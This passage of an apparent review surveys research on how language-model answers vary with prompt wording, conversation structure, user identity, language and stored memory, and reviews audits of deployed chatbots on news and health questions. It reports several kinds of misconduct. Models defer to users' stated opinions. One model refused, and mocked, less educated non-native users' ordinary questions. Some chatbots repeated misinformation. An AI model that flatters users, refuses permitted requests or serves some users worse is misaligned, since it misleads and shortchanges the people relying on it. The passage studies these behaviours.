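Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law, but all the answers came from one model, so it doesn't describe an effect of model size. Part of the relationship is arithmetic, because one failed answer among 11 lowers the average and increases the variation. Some of the new versions only paraphrased the request or changed its tone, but others added irrelevant background, made the request vaguer or introduced typing errors.

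The most stable instructions tended to use technical terms and state exactly what to do, such as "compare and contrast". This might only mean that such tasks are easier, so the researchers built a tool that rewrites vague requests in the same style, turning "fix the code" into "debug the implementation based on syntax standards". In code generation, the tool reduced the variation in scores by 40.7%. This is better evidence that precise wording helps, although the tool also adds format instructions that the user may not have wanted.

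### Near-identical instructions

In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a prompt that works keeps working after a small edit. They used "cousin prompts", which ask for nearly the same thing in slightly different ways. They started from IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a word count or a ban on commas. GPT-5 meets all the requirements in 95.9% of the IFEval prompts.

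In a pilot experiment, Qwen3-8B was asked for texts of different lengths, with the required number of words changed by ten at a time. Even changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could make the model fail many more of the requests.

For the full test, IFEval++, they gave each original prompt nine cousins, three of each kind in the table.

| Version | Required length | What the prompt asks for |
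|---|---|---|
| Original | At least 400 words | A blog post about the best way to get a good night's sleep |
| Rephrased | At least 400 words | A blog-style article describing the best strategies for getting a good night's sleep |
| Extra requirement | At least 400 words | The original request, in plain text with a blank line between paragraphs |
| Changed requirement | Around 450 words | The original request |

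If a requirement had no number to change, such as answering in a particular file format, the researchers changed the task instead. A language model wrote the cousin prompts, and GPT-5-mini checked them for mistakes. To test the checker, they gave it 3,000 deliberately flawed prompts, and it caught 2,997.

Their measure, reliable@k, is the share of sets in which the model passes all k prompts:

reliable@k = (sets with k passes out of k) / (all sets).

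It resembles pass^k, but pass^k repeats one prompt while reliable@k uses k different ones. Reliable@10 covers the original and all nine cousins.

Dong and colleagues tested 46 models. The table shows the best model overall, the best open model and the worst model. In each of the three middle columns, a set counts as a success only if the model passed the original and all three cousins of that column's kind.

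| | Original alone | With rephrasings | With extra requirements | With changed requirements | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 86.5% | 88.7% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 88.9% | 80.0% | 80.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 41.4% | 33.3% | 34.2% | 22.2% |

The paper's headline drop of up to 61.8% is relative and comes from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model that fell from 58.0% to 22.2%. GPT-5's relative drop was 18.3%.

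Only the rephrasings keep the task the same, and GPT-5's score fell 5.5 points on them. Failures on the other cousin prompts may simply mean that the new requirement was harder. Any model that sometimes fails is also less likely to pass all ten prompts in a set than to pass one. If GPT-5 had an independent 95.9% chance of passing each prompt, it would pass all ten in only 66% of sets. It passed all ten in 78.4%, so its failures must have been concentrated in certain sets.

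To see how much of the inconsistency was due to chance, the researchers ran each original prompt ten times at a temperature of 1. Llama 3.3 70B passed all ten runs for 85.6% of prompts, but passed all ten different versions for 71.0%. For Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 53.0% and 34.8%. Both models were therefore less reliable across small edits to a prompt than across repeated runs, although some of the edits also made the task harder.

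Larger models generally did better, but Qwen3-14B had a higher reliable@10 than Qwen3-32B. Training mattered at least as much as size. Llama 3.3 70B scored 71.0%, while its predecessor of the same size, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 57.1%. Reliability also depended on the kind of requirement. When six leading models were scored across ten versions of a prompt instead of one, their average score dropped 3.1 points for adding a title in a set format and 41 points for writing entirely in capital letters.

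One of the three remedies Dong and colleagues tried was to predict which prompts a model would follow, so that a service could choose a better wording in advance. They measured each prediction method by how often it ranked a prompt the model followed above one it didn't, where guessing gives 50%. The models' own stated confidence reached only 52% to 55%. A small classifier that used a model's internal state from before the model started writing reached 76%. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar advantage for abstention.

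The researchers also tested fine-tuning as a remedy. Training Qwen2.5 7B on general instructions made its reliable@10 slightly worse, while training it on additional cousin prompts raised the score from 34.8% to over 45%. But those prompts were rewrites of the same IFEval originals as the test prompts, and the researchers removed only exact duplicates. The result therefore shows that a model can learn to handle variations on familiar tasks, but not that the improvement carries over to new ones.

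The last remedy was to use more computation on each answer. Longer reasoning usually helped, especially for GPT-5-mini, but it made Qwen3-32B worse. Generating several answers and keeping one that passed the check worked best. Qwen3-4B with three attempts at each prompt scored higher than Llama 3.3 70B with one. The program that selected answers applied the same rules as the one that marked them, so the score is in effect pass@k for a whole set of prompts. The method suits word counts, which software can check before the user sees the answer, but it doesn't help with a medical diagnosis.

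### How much of the sensitivity comes from the scoring

Hua and colleagues argue that researchers have mistaken faults in their marking for faults in the models. If the correct option is B and a model writes out the text of option B instead of the letter, a rigid marking program counts the answer as wrong. Another common method compares the probabilities of the option letters as the next token, instead of having the model write an answer. This can mislead if the model would have started with "The answer is". With either method, rewording the question can change the score by changing only the form of a correct answer.

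One study gave seven models 12 versions of the prompts in six tests. It compared rigid marking with marking by Gemini 2.0 Flash, which judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On a science test, Gemma 2's accuracy under rigid marking ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With Gemini as the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The consistency of the four open models' rankings also rose from 0.30 to 0.92, on a scale where 1 means that every version of the prompt produces the same ranking.

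The judge does not seem to have been too lenient. Human markers largely agreed with it, and on a mathematics test whose marking program already recognised equivalent expressions, the two methods gave almost the same results. So the objection is sound, and it undermines much of the evidence from the early studies. It also affects Liu and Chu's work, which measured the probability of a single correct next token.

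The human check also shows that a model's overall accuracy can stay steady while rewording changes its results on individual questions, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. The markers looked at one model's answers to all 12 versions of 50 questions from each test. On 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. On the other 27%, whether the model was right depended on the wording, and that share was 48% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. One odd answer in 12 is enough to put a question in the 27%, so the chance that any particular rewording changes the result is lower. Hua and colleagues take the 73% as evidence of stability, which is reasonable for comparing models but less so for a user with a single question.

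The objection may well apply to Su and colleagues' experiment. GPT-4o scored 33% with question marks, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The punctuation is unlikely to have erased the model's knowledge, so the model may have misread the layout or answered in an unexpected form. Marking the answers again with a more flexible judge could show which happened.

This is less of a problem for the image questions. Rosenthal and colleagues concluded that failures to follow the answer format did not explain their results. The merged tokens are also in the prompt, before the model answers. Still, both teams would agree that multiple-choice tests are a poor guide to how well models answer in their own words. In Rosenthal's study, rankings from the two kinds of test were only weakly related.

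Xie and colleagues used a language model as the judge, so rigid marking can't explain their results, though inconsistent judging might have added some variation. IFEval++ does use a rigid program, but it tests whether models follow instructions about format, so it is right to fail a 380-word post when the prompt asks for at least 400 words. The program can still contain errors, and Dong and colleagues corrected several in the original IFEval, including a check that could not count the symbol "#". In Alkaeed's example, renaming the fields might lead a rigid program to reject a correct answer, but pulmonary oedema is the wrong diagnosis under any marking method.

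### Spreading a request over a conversation

People often explain what they want bit by bit. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban and colleagues gave models an instruction either in one message or in pieces over several turns of a simulated conversation. They ran each instruction repeatedly so they could measure a model's aptitude (how well it does in its better runs) separately from its unreliability (how much its good and bad runs differ).

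Splitting the instruction lowered aptitude by 16% on average but had a larger effect on unreliability. The best and worst runs of the same split instruction differed by 50 points on average. More capable models tended to be more reliable when they received everything in one message, but all models were about equally unreliable in the split conversations.

The researchers identified four causes. Models attempted a complete answer too early and filled the gaps with assumptions. They then relied too heavily on their own earlier attempts, even when these were wrong. They gave too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to the ones between. They also wrote long answers, which probably introduced more assumptions. These results suggest that when a conversation has gone wrong, the user may do better to start again with all the requirements in one message. But the models date from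 the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect may have changed.

Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, tested more recent models on a different problem, in which the earlier conversation contradicts the instruction. In one version, they told a model to answer every question with "USA" and inserted 1 to 50 invented turns in which the assistant had answered "EU". They then asked a new question and recorded whether the model followed the instruction or the pattern. In other versions, the instruction set a task, such as translating into Russian when all the earlier replies were in French.

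The table shows how often some of the 13 models followed the instruction, averaged over conversations of different lengths. (Camassa and Shiller print two figures for GPT-5.2 with a fixed phrase.)

| | Fixed phrase | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 10% or 17% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 64% | 92% |
| Hermes-4 70B without reasoning | 2% | 4% |
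| Hermes-4 70B with reasoning | 68% | 60% |
| Qwen3 30B | 4% | 42% |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 32% |

Neither size nor general ability explains the fixed-phrase results. Llama 3.3 and Hermes-4 have the same number of parameters but were at opposite ends of the range, and the larger Qwen3 model did worse than the smaller one. Scores on GPQA did not predict which models would keep to a fixed phrase. Reasoning helped both models tested with and without it, although Hermes-4 sometimes reached the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote the wrong one.

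Further tests on three models suggested that drift depends most on how repetitive the earlier replies are. Models drifted quickly when each earlier reply was a single word, even if they had to read the question to choose it. They took longer to drift when the replies were varied sentences. A long run of near-identical short answers, as in a sorting task, may therefore be riskier than an ordinary conversation.

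A low score in this experiment isn't always a fault. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 87% of fixed-phrase instructions that agreed with its training, such as repeating that the earth is round, but only 6% of those that didn't, such as repeating that the earth is flat. When it abandoned instructions of the second kind, it returned to the truth. And a user who has accepted "EU" 50 times without complaint may no longer want "USA". But someone who moves the same conversation from one assistant to another can get opposite behaviour.

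The models were also poor at predicting how firmly they would hold to an instruction. When Camassa and Shiller asked the models what they would do next in the fixed-phrase tests, the predictions were right 83.5% of the time, mostly because the models predicted that they would follow the pattern and usually did. Llama 3.3 70B, however, almost always followed the instruction but predicted that it would in only 14% of trials.

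## Experiments that change who seems to be asking

Clues about who is asking can change a model's answer to the same question. To measure this, researchers ask one set of questions several times, changing only the description of the user, the quality of their English, the language or dialect they write in, or the opinion they express. A model whose answers vary between identical runs will also answer users differently by chance, so researchers need many questions or repeated runs before they can attribute a difference to the clue.

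Some differences between answers are welcome, such as explaining a fever differently to a doctor and a ten-year-old. They become a reliability problem when one user gets a false answer, a refusal, or an answer that leaves out something they need. Tone is a separate matter, since a correct answer can still be insulting.

### Invented profiles and real names

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put a short biography of the user before each multiple-choice question. Of the 1,817 questions, 817 tested common misconceptions and 1,000 came from science exams. The biographies varied the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin, and a control condition had no biography. The results describe older models: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B.

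On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers. On the science questions, Claude did clearly worse for less educated users, while GPT-4's small drop could have been due to chance. Users who were both less educated and non-native speakers fared worst overall. Country mattered less for highly educated users, although Claude did worse for those from Iran.

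Claude also refused almost 11% of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when it saw no biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused these users no more often than they did without a biography. Poole-Dayan and colleagues included refused questions when they calculated accuracy, so refusals explain part of Claude's lower score. When they read the refusals, they found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's replies to less educated users. In one, Claude declined because the terminology seemed too far from the user's life in a "small village". Claude had often answered the same questions correctly for other users, so it didn't lack the knowledge to answer them.

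Researchers have since tried related tests on newer models, and *Who's Asking?* still found gaps of this kind in 2025.

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, an OpenAI study by Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), had a more reassuring result. ChatGPT can store a user's first name, so the researchers took the opening messages of real conversations and generated new replies as if the user had a different name. Their private data held 1.1 million English prompts from late 2023 and early January 2024. A language model rated the replies on nine criteria, including accuracy, completeness and clarity. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in quality between names associated with men and women, or among names associated with Asian, Black, Hispanic and white people.

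They also looked for replies that reinforced harmful stereotypes. One request asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose ChatGPT picks each meaning half the time, whatever the user's name. In a quarter of random pairs, the woman will get education and the man engineering, which looks like a stereotype. In another quarter, they will get the reverse. To remove this effect of chance, the team calculated

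net rate = (share of pairs that fit the stereotype) − (share of pairs that reverse it),

which is zero in this example. Across random English requests, the net rate for gender was below 0.1%. It was higher for open-ended tasks, exceeding 2% when the old GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote stories. For the actual ECE request, the name did affect which meaning ChatGPT chose, but the difference disappeared when the researchers changed "5" projects to "some" projects.

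These two studies conflict less than they seem to. The most striking refusals came from Claude, and OpenAI tested only its own models. A first name is also a weaker clue than a biography that states someone's lack of schooling, and it suggests gender and ethnicity more than education. Poole-Dayan and colleagues concede that their generated biographies may caricature people and exaggerate the results.

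Swapping names probably understates the differences between real users, because groups also differ in how they write and what they ask about, and a name swap holds both constant. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Averaging over everyday requests can also hide a large effect on a few difficult ones, which are the kind test designers select. So the study is good evidence that a name alone rarely affected quality on ordinary requests, but weak evidence that ChatGPT served every group equally well.

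### How well the user writes

Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tested the effect of non-native English. They took real writing requests in Chinese, such as drafting an email or summarising a text, and had Qwen3-32B translate each one into English several times, imitating writers of different ability. The instructions set a level from 1 (very poor) to 4 (excellent) on each of five scales that teachers use to mark learners' essays: content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar, and mechanics such as spelling and punctuation. The least fluent version of one request begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate", and a more fluent version begins "Your foreign friend is going to introduce Chinese cuisine to classmates".

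The researchers gave 5,000 of these prompts to 34 open models, and Qwen3.8-27B rated the answers from 1 to 5. The paper reports these ratings as correctness, but they cover overall quality, including helpfulness, creativity and detail as well as accuracy. The ratings correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.55).

Each extra level on a scale raised quality by an estimated 0.04 to 0.14 points. For comparison, a model with ten times as many parameters gained about 0.21 points. One level makes little difference, but a weak writer is likely to score low on several scales at once. If the effects simply add up, moving from the lowest to the highest level on all four scales in the analysis would be worth roughly 0.8 to 1.4 points. (The researchers left out organisation because it overlapped too much with the other scales.)

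Part of this gap may come from missing information. The judge compared each answer with a polished translation of the original request, which the model never saw. A level 1 request can be vague as well as ungrammatical, and human raters gave the translations 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the meaning. A model can't supply details that the translation lost. The user still gets a worse answer, but it might help if the model asked a question before writing.

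Prompts with weak organisation, thin content or a limited vocabulary tended to get replies with the same weaknesses, but spelling and grammar mistakes in a prompt did not lead to noticeably more mistakes in the reply. Someone who asks for help with an email because they struggle to organise their ideas may therefore get a poorly organised email. These findings are less secure than the one about quality, because they come from only three models and the analysis did not adjust for prompt length.

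Zhou and colleagues conclude that higher-level weaknesses matter more than surface mistakes, but their results only partly support this. Content was one of the two strongest predictors of answer quality, but the other was mechanics, and vocabulary had a smaller effect.

More recent commercial models also give less information to users who sound less knowledgeable. In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 low-risk health questions both in accurate medical terms with a clear structure and in looser, less technical language. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.6-Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and the older Llama 3.3 70B. The models almost never avoided a question, and two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 replies. But all five models omitted more of the useful medical content when the wording was less technical.

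The difference was small, about 0.12 points on a five-point scale of missing substance. The gap between the best model, DeepSeek, and the worst, Llama, was nearly seven times as large, so switching from Llama to DeepSeek would help a user more than learning medical terms. Informal wording alone made no difference. Citing an authority, as in "According to ADA guidelines", made English replies less informative by about as much as low health literacy did. When Xu and colleagues told the models to keep the medical content the same for every user, the missing substance fell by about 8% in Claude but rose slightly in DeepSeek.

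The refusals that Poole-Dayan and colleagues found in Claude 3 Opus did not recur in Xu and colleagues' study. That is encouraging, but the study isn't a direct retest, because it used only low-risk questions and changed the wording instead of adding a biography.

Small changes can matter more when the answer is a decision. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) edited messages from patients and asked four models whether the patient should manage at home, see a clinician or receive a resource such as a lab test. Some edits added typos or extra spaces, while others made the tone more uncertain or "colourful", meaning dramatic or full of slang. The models included GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 3, which are now old.

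When deciding whether patients should manage at home, models changed their recommendations 12.9% of the time with colourful language, 7.0% with typos and 6.4% with extra spaces. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes a 7 to 9% increase in advice to manage at home, but those figures cover changes in both directions. The paper separately measures shifts towards less care, which for this decision were 6.5% with colourful language and only 1.0% with typos. The typo figure could be chance. Extra spaces led to about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones.

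A model might have good reason to change its advice if an edit changed the medical facts. To check for this, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, had physicians judge the original and edited cases, with no physician seeing two versions of the same case. They then looked only at cases where the physicians' majority recommendation was the same before and after the edit. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over two changes of tone and two changes to the patient's gender.

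| | Overall | Manage at home | See a clinician | Test or referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| MedGemma 27B | −1.3 | −3.7 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.5 | −4.6 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 | −2.2 | −6.0 | −2.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −13.0 | −6.9 | −16.3 | −15.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | −14.2 | −0.7 | −12.5 | −19.5 |

(DeepSeek's overall figure does not match the other three. It would if the figure for managing at home were −10.7.)

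The physicians' answers were stable partly because the researchers selected cases on which most physicians had not changed their minds. The models' loss of accuracy is still informative, especially because GPT-4o had been slightly more accurate than the physicians on the original cases. These models are also well behind current ones.

The 2025 experiment found that edits pushed models towards recommending too little care, while the 2026 one found that models usually recommended too much. These findings can both be true because the earlier work measured movement from a model's own first answer, whereas the later work compared models with physicians. The models also differed from one another, and under some edits Qwen2.5 often missed patients who needed care.

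Dialect can act as a clue in the same way. Gourabathina and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models associated African American English with racial stereotypes. That research shows that models infer things about a speaker from dialect, but it doesn't measure whether the speaker gets worse answers.

### The language of the question

In *Facts Do Care About Your Language*, Berman, Kansal and Liu (2025) put 54 school questions to two versions of Llama 3.1 in 12 languages. Each question had a list of words a good answer should contain, such as "sunlight" and "glucose" for photosynthesis. Bilingual people checked the answers in four languages, and the table shows the share of the expected words they found.

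| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 94.4% | 97.5% |
| Persian | not reported | 87.4% |
| Hindi | 51.2% | 77.3% |
| Hebrew | 27.3% | 69.3% |

The larger model narrowed the gap but did not close it. The checkers also rated incorrect information from 1 (none) to 3 (clearly incorrect). The 70B model's Persian answers were less complete than its English ones but no less accurate, scoring 1.06 against 1.09. Its Hebrew answers left out more and also contained more mistakes, scoring 1.44.

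Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, found a similar pattern in five small and medium-sized models other than Llama 3.1, which dates from 2024. They wrote 20 requests for advice on topics such as health and business, without any cultural clues, and translated them into five languages. Each model answered each request ten times per language, and Cohere's Command A model scored the answers out of five. Every model did best in English, and answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were consistently worse than those in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese.

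A judge that preferred English text could produce this result. To check, Jain and Chopra translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English, and had Command A score them again. Answers first written in English still scored higher, even in Hindi translation. This is good evidence that the Hindi answers had worse content, but the researchers did not repeat the check for Swahili or Hebrew. The Hebrew result is more credible because it agrees with that of Berman and colleagues, who used no model as a judge.

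The language also changed what the advice was about. After Jain and Chopra translated all the answers into English, a model could usually identify the original language from the cultural context. That context may be useful to someone who asks in Hindi because they live in India, but less so to someone in London who is more comfortable in Hindi.

In Xu and colleagues' health test, four of the five models left out less in Chinese than in English. Chinese was also among the stronger languages in Jain and Chopra's test, so the disadvantage seems to affect particular languages rather than all languages other than English.

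### The user's opinion

In the basic test for sycophancy, researchers ask a factual question once on its own and once with an opinion attached, such as "I think the answer is B". If B is wrong, and the model answers the plain question correctly but switches to B when the opinion is attached, it has deferred to the user.

Average accuracy can hide this. A model might get 80 of 100 questions right when the user gives no opinion, 62 when the user suggests a wrong answer, and 91 when the user suggests the right one. If half the users suggest the right answer, its average accuracy is 76.5%, only slightly below 80%, even though the user's opinion can change its score by 29 points. A good test therefore reports accuracy separately for right and wrong suggestions. It also repeats the question without an opinion to measure how often the answer changes anyway.

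In another version, the user asks "Are you sure?" after the model answers. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports that Sharma and colleagues found models often abandoned correct answers under this mild pressure. Later work reviewed in the same paper suggests that models agree more often when users state their view in the original question than when they object afterwards. It also suggests that models defer more to "I believe" than to a belief attributed to someone else.

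Questions about personal conduct have no answer key, so Cheng and colleagues' test, ELEPHANT, uses judgements from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a conflict and readers judge who was in the wrong. A language model then checks whether each tested model's reply tells the user that they did anything wrong. Jain and colleagues report that models affirmed the user's behaviour in 42% of cases where the readers had found it inappropriate. A model that blamed everybody would score zero, so this figure has to be read alongside results for users whom the readers supported. Reddit's readers may also be harsher than a user's friends would be.

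Training partly explains this behaviour, because people who rate answers can reward agreement. A user who wants an independent answer can try leaving their own view out of the question, if the assistant doesn't already know it.

### What the assistant remembers

Many assistants now store notes about their users and add them to later prompts. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a user's belief can then influence an answer even when the user doesn't restate it.

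Jain and colleagues measured this with 38 American college students, who used a chatbot for two weeks and sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice, with no background or with different kinds of context, and used Cheng and colleagues' method to measure how often the advice was too agreeable. With a stored profile summarising the user, agreement rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. For GPT-5.1, neither the profile nor the full conversation made a significant difference.

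The profile had no significant effect on Llama 4 Scout, but the user's full conversation raised its agreement by 25%. An artificial conversation unconnected with the user raised it by 15%, so having any long conversation in the prompt may explain much of that increase. The same artificial conversation raised Gemini's agreement by 9%, far less than the profile did.

The students also rated explanations of political topics that Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini wrote with and without the student's conversation. The explanations moved towards a student's own views only when the model could infer those views. GPT-4.1 Mini inferred them at least somewhat accurately for 71% of the students, and Claude for 45%. When a model inferred them correctly, its explanations scored about 0.25 to 0.5 points higher on a four-point scale of how well they reflected the student's views.

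GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, was the newest model in the experiment. Its result shows that memory doesn't always make a model more agreeable, but a result from one model isn't enough to show that its 2026 successors and competitors behave the same way.

Researchers have since designed tests specifically for memory. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka and colleagues, 2026) uses questions that call for a neutral, factual answer and checks whether a stored belief or trait changes that answer inappropriately. For example, a note that someone distrusts vaccines might reasonably affect how an assistant explains the evidence, but not what it says the evidence shows. *OP-Bench* (Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds a test for invented memories, using questions about plausible things the user never told the assistant to check whether it claims to remember them.

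*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tests whether agents save a user's mistaken claims in the user's profile or in the "skills" they reuse for later tasks. A claim saved there can affect work in which the user never mentions it.

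## Audits of deployed chatbots and trials with real users

Most people use a model through a product such as ChatGPT or Gemini. The product may search the web, it follows hidden instructions from the company, and the company can update it without telling anyone. Most experiments on wording and on users' identities send prompts directly to a model rather than through a product. An audit puts questions to the finished product and marks the answers, which are closer to what users get. But the auditors usually can't tell whether an error came from the model, the search results or the hidden instructions.

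### The same questions every day

In summer 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began a ten-week test, asking leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. According to Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff marked the answers by hand on five criteria: factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and balance on questions that matter to democracy. The Turkish news report *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, from TRT Haber, lists the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

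The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the core misinformation behind some of the more sensitive topics. Many of their errors came from outdated information. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave asylum seekers' weekly allowance as £8.86, although it had risen to £9.95 in June 2025.

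Several chatbots also presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied to all of it, so the same answer can be right for a user in England but wrong for one in Scotland.

Other answers changed from day to day. Several chatbots correctly said on some days that England last won a major football trophy in 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, but on other days they said 2022.

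Gemini made a subtler mistake when asked on 4 August how many migrants had reached the UK by small boat in the first half of 2026. It answered 12,210. Full Fact worked out that Gemini had taken the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July. The result wrongly includes people who arrived on 1 August, but a user who checked the figures and the subtraction would have found them correct.

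A single round of questions would have missed the changes between days, but the cause of those changes is uncertain. A chatbot might give a new answer because of random sampling, a different search result or an update. Asking each question several times a day would help to separate these causes, since sampling also produces variation within a day. *Jagged competencies*, a study of academic research tasks, also repeated its prompts, testing ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral over fifteen weeks. It found that they differed significantly in reliability and consistency.

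The chatbots resisted well-known misinformation, but they may not resist new rumours. In a separate analysis, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online. Multiple models repeated misinformation, in some cases after Full Fact had published an article about the claim.

### Questions about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC ran a much broader audit, published as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers, in 14 languages, from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They judged each answer on accuracy, sourcing, context and whether it separated fact from opinion.

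About 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. TechSpot's *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong* treats all of these as errors, but an answer could also fail because of a poor source or missing context. According to the German broadcaster DW, which took part, 31% of answers had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major factual errors, so 20% is the better estimate of how often a chatbot got the facts seriously wrong. The people who marked the answers knew the news well, but their employers have a stake in how chatbots use their reporting.

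The earlier BBC study that the EBU built on had also found outdated answers. Tech.co's *Study* reports that ChatGPT had named Rishi Sunak as prime minister after he lost office, much as DeepSeek did with Starmer in 2026.

The start-up Forum AI published another news audit in May 2026, based on more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error, and that 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Forum AI also found that the answers that looked most professional and had the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain factual errors.

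Forum AI marked the answers with its own AI model, built with expert advice, so any mistakes by that model affect the results. Anthropic responded by asking to see the data. The questions, chatbots and markers all differed from the EBU's, so the two audits can't show whether news answers improved or got worse between 2025 and 2026.

Search can also introduce errors. Stanford HAI's *Reading today's headlines through AI* describes an audit that tested six chatbots on news from six regional BBC services, only one of which publishes in English. Nine of the ten websites the chatbots cited most were mainly in English, with English Wikipedia cited most often. The chatbots did worse on Hindi news. English sources may report different figures from local ones, so someone who asks in Hindi can get a worse answer even if the model understands Hindi perfectly.

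### Ten identical questions

Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025), in *Unstable Intelligence*, tested whether ChatGPT could predict the results of business research. They asked it whether each of 719 hypotheses, drawn from 127 articles in marketing and management journals, was true or false. A hypothesis counted as true if the published study had supported it. They asked about each one ten times in identical words, in mid-2024 and again in mid-2025.

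| | GPT-3.5 (2024) | GPT-5 mini (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 76.5% | 80.0% |
| Right all ten times | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Wrong all ten times | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Same answer all ten times | 80.2% | 86.8% |
| Mixed answers | 19.8% | 13.2% |

News of the study spread with a figure of 73%, the share of hypotheses that ChatGPT judged correctly all ten times. Washington State University's *AI gets a D* describes it as the share of statements that ChatGPT "consistently estimated" accurately, which readers could easily mistake for the share it answered consistently. That share was higher, at 86.8%, because it includes the 13.9% that ChatGPT got wrong every time.

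Most of GPT-5 mini's errors were therefore not random. If it had had an independent 80% chance of being right on each attempt, it would have got all ten right for only about 11% of the hypotheses. Cicek and colleagues advise managers to ask important questions several times and compare the answers. This would catch the hypotheses with mixed answers, but not the slightly larger group that GPT-5 mini got wrong every time.

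The average also hides a strong tendency to answer "true". On hypotheses that the published studies had not supported, accuracy was 13.6% in 2024 and 16.4% in 2025, far below the 50% expected from tossing a coin. ChatGPT still scored 80% overall because most of the hypotheses were supported. Let u be the share that were not. Even if ChatGPT got every supported hypothesis right, its accuracy could be no higher than

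(1 − u) × 100% + u × 16.4%.

For GPT-5 mini to score 80%, at most about 24% of the statements can have been false. A program that always answered "true" would therefore have scored at least 76%, at most four points below GPT-5 mini. Cicek and colleagues correct for guessing by comparing ChatGPT with a coin toss, which turns 80% into 60% but still overstates its skill.

This could be a form of sycophancy, but ChatGPT may also have learned that published hypotheses are usually supported. Some of its "errors" may be correct, because a study can fail to find a real effect, and Cicek and colleagues acknowledge that they can't verify which hypotheses are true. The comparison between years is also weak evidence about the best models of 2025, because the model tested that year, GPT-5 mini, was a smaller version of GPT-5.

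### Health and money

In February 2025, Tiller and colleagues asked five chatbots (Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok) ten questions on each of five topics: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They published this health audit in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. Of the 250 answers, 49.6% were problematic (30% somewhat and 19.6% highly), according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026).

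The study's figure of half exaggerates how often ordinary users will get bad health answers. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Generative artificial intelligence driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026), the researchers designed their prompts to push the chatbots towards misinformation or advice against medical guidelines, which is a sensible way to find weaknesses. The chatbots were also more than a year old by the time the study appeared.

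An audit of newer chatbots, *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, found fewer problems. It examined 11 answers from each of four chatbots about a single wrist injury. Eight of the 44 answers (18.2%) contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, and none met the criterion for potentially harmful advice. All eight came from Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and none from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity. The models may have improved, but the questions were also different and much narrower.

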